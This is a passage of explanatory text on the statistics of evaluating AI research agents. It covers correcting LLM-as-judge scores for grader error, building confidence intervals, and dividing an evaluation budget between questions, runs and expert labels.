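A set of questions can go from too hard to too easy as agents improve. Some open models now answer about 70% of BrowseComp questions, and leading products answer more than 90%. A small pilot with both systems can show whether the questions are at a useful level of difficulty. Partial credit also helps, because two reports that both miss some required facts can still differ in how many they find.

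### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

More questions and runs reduce chance variation, but they don't remove a grader's consistent errors. Correcting those requires two error rates, which an evaluator can estimate from a calibration set of expert-labelled reports:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly satisfied criteria that the grader marks as satisfied.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly unsatisfied criteria that it marks as unsatisfied.

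Suppose a report satisfies 50 of 100 criteria, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It will accept 45 of the 50 satisfied criteria and wrongly accept 10 of the other 50, for an observed score of 55%. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

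An observed score of 55% gives a corrected score of (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 50%. A second system's observed 62% becomes 60%, so the grader's errors had reduced a 10-point lead to 7 points.

This assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems. Suppose the grader marks more missing facts as present in the second system's reports because they are polished, so that its specificity on them is only 0.7. The second system's corrected score is then (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 53%, and its lead is 3 points instead of 10. At a specificity of 0.66, the lead would be zero.

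Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this mistake picked the wrong winner. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
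| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse. *Youden's J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

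PPI++ starts with the experts' average on the labelled answers and adjusts it using the grader's scores, with less weight on those scores when the grader is unreliable. It identified the correct winner but overestimated the lead. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between the systems.

### How precise the corrected score is

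The error rates are also estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides an interval that accounts for their uncertainty. Suppose the corrected score of 50% rests on 2,400 grader verdicts and 200 expert labels, with half the labels on satisfied criteria and half on unsatisfied ones. Its 95% interval is about 42% to 58%. Unlimited grader verdicts would narrow the interval only to 43% to 57%.

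If the experts marked 200 randomly chosen criteria and the evaluator ignored the grader, the interval would also be about 43% to 57%. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before this correction can beat using the experts' labels alone. None of the seven graders in the study was accurate enough at predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set. Graders tend to be more accurate on narrow factual criteria, so the correction is more likely to be worthwhile for them.

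### Dividing a fixed budget

The number of questions needed depends on the smallest lead that matters. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point lead requires about (2.8 × 20 / 5)², or 125 questions. A 10-point lead requires about 31. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of questions, and the same rule applies to repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

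If questions are free, it's better to add questions than runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions) / questions + (variance between runs) / (questions × runs per question)

Adding questions reduces the error from both question selection and run-to-run variation, while repeating runs reduces only the latter. The team ran OpenAI's o4-mini research agent eight times on each of 100 questions that require combining several documents. It averaged 74.6%, and about two-thirds of the variance came from differences between questions. Running each question once would give a standard error of about 4.4 points. Eight runs per question lower it only to 3.7, while the same total number of runs spread over 800 different questions would lower it to 1.5.

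Another formula in the same paper divides by the total number of attempts. For eight runs of 100 questions, it gives 1.5 points because it treats eight attempts at one question as eight separate questions. An evaluator who uses it will be far too confident in the result.

However, good questions about information-dense subjects aren't free, because someone has to research the answers and write the rubric. The best number of runs per question is then:

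√[(variance between runs / variance between questions) × (cost of a question / cost of a run)]

Suppose the two variances are equal after pairing, a question with its rubric costs $60, and one run of both systems costs $5, including grading. The formula gives √12, or about three runs per question.

Human labels have to come out of the same budget. Suppose the evaluator has $6,000 and pays two experts $31 an hour each to check ten criteria per report, at half an hour a report. The table uses the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, estimates its error rates separately for each system, and assumes three runs per question. The last three columns are standard errors for the corrected lead, in points:

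| Questions | Labels per system | From questions and runs | From labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 480 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 720 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the two squares. The middle plan, which spends half the money on labels, is the most precise. In practice, labels add somewhat less precision than this, because verdicts on the same report aren't independent. Even the middle plan has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, and halving that would take about four times the budget.
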